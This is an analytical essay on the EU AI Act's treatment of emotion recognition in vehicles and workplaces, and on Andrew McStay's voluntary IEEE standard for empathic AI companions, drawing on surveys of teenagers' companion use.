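Suppose a delivery firm fits its vans with a camera that tracks the driver's eyelids and head, and sounds an alarm when the driver starts nodding off. The Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, so the firm can use the camera without relying on the safety exception. Data protection law still applies, but the deletion rules in the Vehicle Safety Regulation may not, because they concern systems that manufacturers build into new vehicles and the firm added this one itself.

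The supplier then offers an update that uses the same footage to score how irritable each driver looked and sends the score to a manager after the shift. Irritation is an emotion, the software infers it from the driver's face, and the van is the driver's workplace, so the ban applies. The safety exception does not cover these scores, even if the firm argues that angry people drive dangerously. It covers only what is strictly necessary to protect life and health, and a score that arrives after the shift cannot prevent a crash during it. The lawful alarm does not justify the update either, since the firm may not use safety data for another purpose.

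A system that detected rage and immediately warned the driver, without keeping a record or telling the manager, would be harder to judge. It infers an emotion, so it needs the exception. Michel Valstar, the founder of Blueskeye, which sells emotion AI, believes the Act allows safety measures for emotionally distracted drivers, including employees. He wrote this in Blueskeye's *What does the EU AI Act mean for Affective Computing*, which he updated in February 2024, a year before the Commission published its narrow guidelines. To meet the test of strict necessity, the firm would probably have to show that detecting anger prevents crashes that a simple warning about speed or lane drift would not. Burnett told McStay and Urquhart that trying to improve a driver's mood can itself be distracting.

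Valstar also objects to the legal distinction between emotions and physical states, because an emotion is a physical state too. Stress is hard to classify, since McStay and Urquhart listed it beside fatigue and intoxication, while the Commission's guidelines discuss stress monitoring as something that would need an exception. A supplier could not safely assume that a "stress alert" is outside the ban just because a fatigue alert is.

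The manager has two ways to keep monitoring the drivers without scoring their moods from their faces. One is to collect the drowsiness alarms and rank drivers by how tired they seem. The workplace ban does not prevent this, although the Act lists AI that evaluates workers' performance as high-risk and data protection law restricts the reuse of the alarms. The other is to remove the camera and score "aggression" from acceleration and braking, as Morrison described. McStay and Urquhart treated such data as non-biometric, but they wrote before legislators widened the Act's definition. The wider definition mentions behavioural characteristics, so a driver could argue that the ban covers driving style.

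### A total ban or lighter rules

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a public interest group in Washington, wants much tighter restrictions than McStay has asked for. EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024), sent that December, call for a ban on emotion recognition in all contexts. EPIC also urged the Dutch authority to apply the existing workplace and education ban without its medical and safety exceptions or, failing that, to interpret them narrowly. A national regulator can interpret the exceptions narrowly, but it can hardly remove them from an EU law.

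EPIC argues that the technology does not work, citing the review by Barrett and her colleagues that McStay also uses, and that it misreads Black and disabled people in particular. Its other objections would apply even to an accurate system. Workers would have to manage their expressions as well as do their jobs, and might have to reveal a mental health condition to explain a reading. Some systems predict which workers are dissatisfied, and an employer could use those predictions as a pretext for dismissing people who were organising their colleagues.

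McStay agrees with much of this. He shares the scientific doubts, and in his work on schools he also objected to systems that might work well. But while EPIC concludes from these doubts that nobody should use the technology, McStay and Urquhart wanted developers to open their data and methods to scrutiny. They thought it was not yet clear whether cabin sensing would reduce road deaths.

EPIC argues that emotion recognition is unnecessary in driving because limits on hours, compulsory breaks and sensors for steering and swerving can deal with drowsiness. This is a good argument against a camera in the cab, but a weaker one about the Act's safety exception, since a drowsiness alarm does not need that exception. Unlike limits on working hours, the sensors also call for caution, because the cars paper notes that a company can use steering and acceleration data to judge a driver's temper.

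Andalibi would also go further than the EU, but in a different way. In Interactions she proposed that US law treat all data about emotion as sensitive, including written statements such as "I am sad" and data that don't identify anyone. Including text would cover the emails that the Act's ban leaves out. McStay made a similar point about unidentifiable data in 2020. Andalibi also criticised the Act for protecting people too little in other high-stakes settings, such as healthcare, where patients could lose influence over decisions about their care.

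Valstar argues for lighter rules. He wrote that the Act "will seriously stifle innovation", especially in small companies, because almost every product in the field would count as high-risk. He estimated that a provider needs at least one full-time employee for regulatory work, plus part of several other people's time. He also thought the ban appeared to unintentionally prevent hospitals from using emotion recognition to train doctors in a better bedside manner.

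Blueskeye sells the technology that the Act restricts, but it was already working in heavily regulated industries, and Valstar predicted that companies unable to meet the requirements would buy its services instead. Because he expected his own firm to gain from the burden he was criticising, his complaint on behalf of small firms is somewhat more credible, though the post also advertises his company's readiness to comply.

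Some of the specialists in McStay and Urquhart's study of cars wanted rules because they thought good standards would help the public trust the technology. Karen Bennet, a developer who had worked with carmakers, said engineers kept asking her whether their work was ethical, and that general principles were little help when they had to adjust an algorithm. Clear duties could help those engineers, but they would not reduce a small company's compliance costs, which McStay and Urquhart did not estimate.

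## AI companions: McStay's turn to technical standards

Much of McStay's policy work since 2024 has concerned AI companions, conversational systems that people use as friends, partners or confidants. Many of these systems fall outside the EU's emotion recognition rules. McStay has tried to fill this gap mainly through a voluntary technical standard for companies.

### Why typed conversation falls outside the biometric rules

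Suppose someone types to a chatbot that they have fallen out with their sister and feel worthless. The language model infers distress from the words and writes a comforting reply. This is emotional AI in McStay's sense, but the AI Act's emotion recognition rules don't require the company to tell users that the system infers their moods, because the wording of a message isn't biometric data. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge criticised this gap that October, adding that the Act's prohibitions focus on workplaces and schools and leave out the private settings where people form relationships with companions.

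Other parts of the Act do apply to typed chat. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, and the prohibition on exploiting vulnerable people applies even when a system doesn't use biometric data. But a user can know that a chatbot is a machine without knowing that it is tracking their mood.

A user might instead say the same words aloud. If the software only transcribes the speech and passes the text to the language model, the companion probably stays outside the definition. If it also measures pitch, pace and pauses to infer sadness, it is using biometric data. *The AI Act explained*, a guide by the Dutch law firm Holla, gives the face and the voice as examples of such data. The companion then counts as an emotion recognition system, and the duty to inform users applies. An employer who gave it to staff could also breach the workplace ban.

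Some newer models process audio directly, without separate steps for transcription and emotion detection. Their makers could argue that they never built the models to recognise emotion. That argument may not be enough, since Holla interprets the ban as also covering systems merely capable of recognising emotion.

McStay and Bakir discussed combining voice analysis with language models in a guest post for Responsible AI UK, a research programme that has funded their work. The post is undated, but they wrote it while McStay's standard was still in draft. Their example was a collaboration between Anthropic, which develops Claude, and Hume, an emotional AI company. McStay and Bakir thought the partnership could lead to AI that interprets a person's emotions and responds in conversation.

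They credited Hume's chief executive, the emotion scientist Alan Cowen, with acknowledging the faults of the basic-emotion approach. Hume still infers inner states from outward signals, they wrote, but with "greater precision and credibility", though they gave no figures to support this. They called it problematic to judge people by their emotional expressions at work, at school or in policing, because the premise is faulty. With conversational systems, they worried more that a machine would seem to care about its user.

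The post did not discuss the AI Act. Under the Act, a companion that combined Hume's voice analysis with Claude would probably count as emotion recognition, while Claude responding to typed messages would not, even though a lonely person could become equally dependent on either.

### Weak empathy, strong empathy and the case for soft law

McStay distinguished between weak and strong empathy in an August 2024 interview for the newsletter of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards. An example of strong empathy is someone who sees a stranger lost in a building just before a meeting, recognises the mild panic because they have felt it themselves, and feels moved to help. A machine can detect the signs of panic and give directions without having felt anything, which is weak empathy.

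McStay didn't consider weak empathy bad in itself, and said he would be glad to have a system that got him to his meeting on time. He objected to systems that mislead people into thinking they have strong empathy, particularly those that simulate care to extract personal data. The IEEE standards use the term "emulated empathy" for a machine's imitation of empathy.

In *Emulated Empathy*, published in IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society in June 2025, McStay examined whether a soft-law standard could counter the technology's risks. He accepted that the technology may make systems easier to use and more accessible, but weighed this against the risks of manipulation, the commodification of people's inner lives and detachment from reality. He argued for acting early and for using soft law alongside regulatory safeguards rather than in place of them (McStay, 2025).

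McStay had given practical reasons for soft law in the 2024 interview. He said that some countries had detailed AI laws, some were waiting, and others did not intend to pass any. He thought a standard could be useful in all of them, and he saw "gaping holes in legal provision" that needed attention quickly.

Another reason is that a law about empathy is hard to draft. McStay (2026) warned in *Intimate Functionality*, a July article for Tech Policy Press, that a rule limited to sexual role-play would miss the general-purpose assistant that a teenager confides in. A rule about companionship or emotional support would have to define empathic design in a statute, and a well-funded developer could easily argue that its product fell just outside the definition.

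### What IEEE 7014.1-2026 recommends

McStay chaired the working group that wrote IEEE 7014.1-2026, with Ben Bland as vice-chair and Karen Bennet as secretary. He had interviewed both for his research, Bland on toys and Bennet on cars. According to IEEE (2026), the project was authorised in March 2024 and the standards board approved the text on 12 February 2026. The standard was published in June.

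Around 70 people took part. McStay wrote in 2026 that they came from every continent, but in 2024 he had acknowledged that the group's reach was uneven. Meetings took place by conference call, and only very committed volunteers would join in the middle of the night.

The standard covers general-purpose AI marketed as an empathic partner, personal AI, companion, co-pilot, agent or assistant. It applies whether the system uses text, voice or video, so it includes the typed conversations that the EU's definition leaves out. It covers mainstream assistants as well as apps sold as friends or girlfriends. A broader parent standard, IEEE 7014-2024, sets out general principles for emulated empathy in AI.

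The document contains 29 recommendations, which apply from a product's first concept to its withdrawal. McStay's article and the Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* describe what developers should do, including:

- Explain weak empathy to new users, and repeat the explanation during long sessions.
- Mark replies that simulate emotional support.
- Look for early signs of dependency, and direct distressed users to human help.
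- Avoid flattery and other techniques that keep people talking for longer.
- Protect children and vulnerable users through the design of the product.
- Avoid deceptive imitation of real people.

Other recommendations deal with privacy, "ghostbots" that imitate the dead, and whose interests the system serves. A section on intimate and sexual interaction covers consent, age verification and the misuse of deepfakes.

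Some of this safety advice could lead to the closer surveillance that McStay has long warned about. To notice that a user is becoming dependent, a company has to monitor how often they return, what they confide and perhaps how their mood changes. The standard's recommendations on privacy would have to limit how the company used this information.

The standard is voluntary. IEEE classes it as a "recommended practice", which advises developers on what they should do rather than setting mandatory requirements for claiming conformity. IEEE cannot fine a company for ignoring it or take a product off the market. It is also not one of the harmonised European standards that give companies a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The Lab hopes regulators and courts will cite it as evidence of reasonable design. If they did, a company that had ignored the advice on dependency might find it harder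 to defend itself after a user came to harm.

### The evidence on public opinion

McStay has co-written two studies of public attitudes that are relevant to these proposals. The first, *On manipulation by emotional AI* (Bakir, Laffer, McStay and colleagues, 2024), began with ten online focus groups, held in 2021 with 46 people in total. A moderator took each group through a fictional story about emotional AI in everyday places, such as a hire car and a bus station. In most settings, participants made a simple choice, then saw one fairly good outcome and one less good one.

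Participants worried about manipulation in two of the settings: a Facebook feed containing a deepfake of the broadcaster David Attenborough, and a toy dinosaur that responded to a child's speech and expressions. Ron, one of the older participants, suspected that the toy would detect a child struggling to read so that its maker could sell the parents another product.

The researchers then surveyed 2,068 UK adults between 29 June and 1 July 2022. Most (59%) were uncomfortable with the use of deepfakes and social media bots to promote political and social causes, while 19% were comfortable. Opinion was split on a toy that would detect emotion in a child's voice and perhaps try to cheer the child up, with 38% comfortable, 34% uncomfortable and 28% saying they didn't know. But 68% were concerned about where the emotion data would go, and 63% about what the toy might say or advise.

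The toy question is more relevant to companions. Deepfakes and bots can stir up emotions without detecting anyone's, so answers to the first question are weak evidence of attitudes to emotional AI. The survey took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It measured fear of manipulation rather than manipulation itself, and Bakir and colleagues acknowledged that evidence of actual manipulation was lacking or unclear.

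In their review of earlier research, they separated emotion profiling through biometrics from profiling through text, images and recommender systems. They found few studies of manipulation through biometrics but many that documented attempts at it on social media, though the effects on what people believe were less clear. Because of the EU's definition, the Act's rules on emotion recognition leave out the kind of profiling for which there is more evidence of attempted manipulation.

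Bakir and her colleagues called for firm regulation, recommending that regulators put precaution ahead of enabling innovation where emotion profiling covertly exploits people's vulnerabilities. They also cited research by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, which found that pop-up information from online platforms annoyed users, who increasingly ignored it. The standard's repeated reminders about weak empathy could also annoy users, who might come to ignore them.

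The second study deals with companions directly. McStay and Bakir (2026), in *Do AI Companions Understand?*, surveyed 1,009 UK teenagers aged 13 to 18 between 7 and 17 November 2025. All of them were already using AI companions. Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) gives the main results:

| Subject | Answers from teenage users |
|---|---|
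| Whether AI companions can think or understand | 56% believe they can |
| Whether AI companions can feel | 77% believe they cannot |
| Trust in their information and advice | 53% moderate to complete trust, 34% neutral, 13% distrust |
| Conversations compared with those with friends | 44% less satisfying, 24% about the same, 32% more satisfying |
| Effect on human friendships | 67% none, 26% helping to make more, 7% replacing some |
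| Confiding something important or serious | 52% have done so at least once |

McStay added in his July article that the survey had screened 1,279 teenagers to find these users, which suggests that about 79% of UK teenagers have used an AI companion. This figure depends on a broad idea of a companion, so it doesn't mean that four in five teenagers have an AI friend. ChatGPT was the most common choice, at 78%, and the main reason for using a companion was to get advice. Only about 5% mentioned romance or sex.

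In the university's announcement, McStay said the belief that AI can think or understand helps explain why teenagers trust its advice and disclose personal information to it. A single survey cannot show that the belief causes the trust, though the explanation is plausible. Bakir, commenting separately, supported efforts to prevent extreme cases like those reported in the United States but warned against "moral panic".

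The results only partly support the standard's diagnosis. McStay wrote that the real harm is confusion between weak and strong empathy, but 77% of these teenagers believed that AI cannot feel, so most of them would learn nothing new from a notice about weak empathy. A notice might help the rest. But people can also become attached to something they know has no feelings, and for them the recommendations against flattery and prolonged use probably matter more than disclosure.

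### Whether voluntary standards help companies avoid binding rules

A company could adopt the easiest recommendations, advertise its commitment to an ethical standard and tell legislators that no law is needed. The Emotional AI Lab gives this worry some support by promoting the document to companies as a "defensible standard" that helps reduce legal and reputational risk.

McStay answered in July 2026 that a standard counts for little until regulators give it "teeth". They could refer to it in codes of practice, compliance guidance or the conditions for public contracts. He argued that this would be much quicker than writing definitions of intimacy from scratch. His answer is reasonable, but it relies on regulators to act, and in the same article he described the UK government and its regulators as historically slow.

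A law that depends on standards may also be delayed until they are finished, as happened with the AI Act's high-risk duties. IEEE 7014.1 is already finished, so it would avoid that delay, but a regulator would still have to turn its advice into duties that an inspector can check. That is easy for the advice on notifying new users, but much harder for the advice on "early signs of dependency".

So far, voluntary standards have not stopped American states from legislating. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (August 2026) counted around 100 chatbot bills in state legislatures this year, 16 of which had become law. New York already requires AI companions to remind users repeatedly that they are talking to a program that cannot feel human emotion. McStay welcomed that rule as effectively a disclosure of emulated empathy, though it does not use that term. His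 own standard came out only in June, so these laws are weak evidence of its effect.

Britain may provide a better test. In June 2026 the UK government announced a ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s and restrictions on "similar intimate functionalities" in other chatbots. McStay wants the government to use the standard to define that phrase. He equates intimate functionality with emulated empathy, which he finds in every general-purpose assistant tuned to sound warm. Under the government's plan, a definition that broad could restrict nearly every chatbot that teenagers use. McStay did not ask for that; he recommended treating emulated empathy as a risk factor and putting the child's best interests first. Those recommendations don't settle which features a regulator should forbid.

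McStay wrote that he and others were already briefing parliamentary groups and European regulators on the standard. The Emotional AI Lab lists a 2025 talk at the European Parliament, *Emotions and Digital Regulation and Strategy in the EU*, and oral evidence in 2026 to the all-party parliamentary groups on AI and on online safety. *Emotion Recognition Systems under the AI Act*, Open Universiteit's programme for an event with the Dutch data protection authority in The Hague on 16 September 2026, lists his keynote, *In-to-me-see? Governing intimate technologies*. None of the four appearances has a known public transcript or summary, so they don't show whether he wants the Act's ban widened, narrowed or left alone.

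McStay also has a professional interest in ethical standards. On his website, he describes himself as a qualified assessor for IEEE CertifAIEd, a programme that evaluates AI systems against ethical criteria, and offers consultancy to AI developers, online platforms, education technology companies and public bodies. The Lab describes its research as independent and funded through competitive, peer-reviewed grants. Demand for ethics assessments would probably rise if regulators made standards binding, so this interest gives him no obvious reason to prefer voluntary rules.
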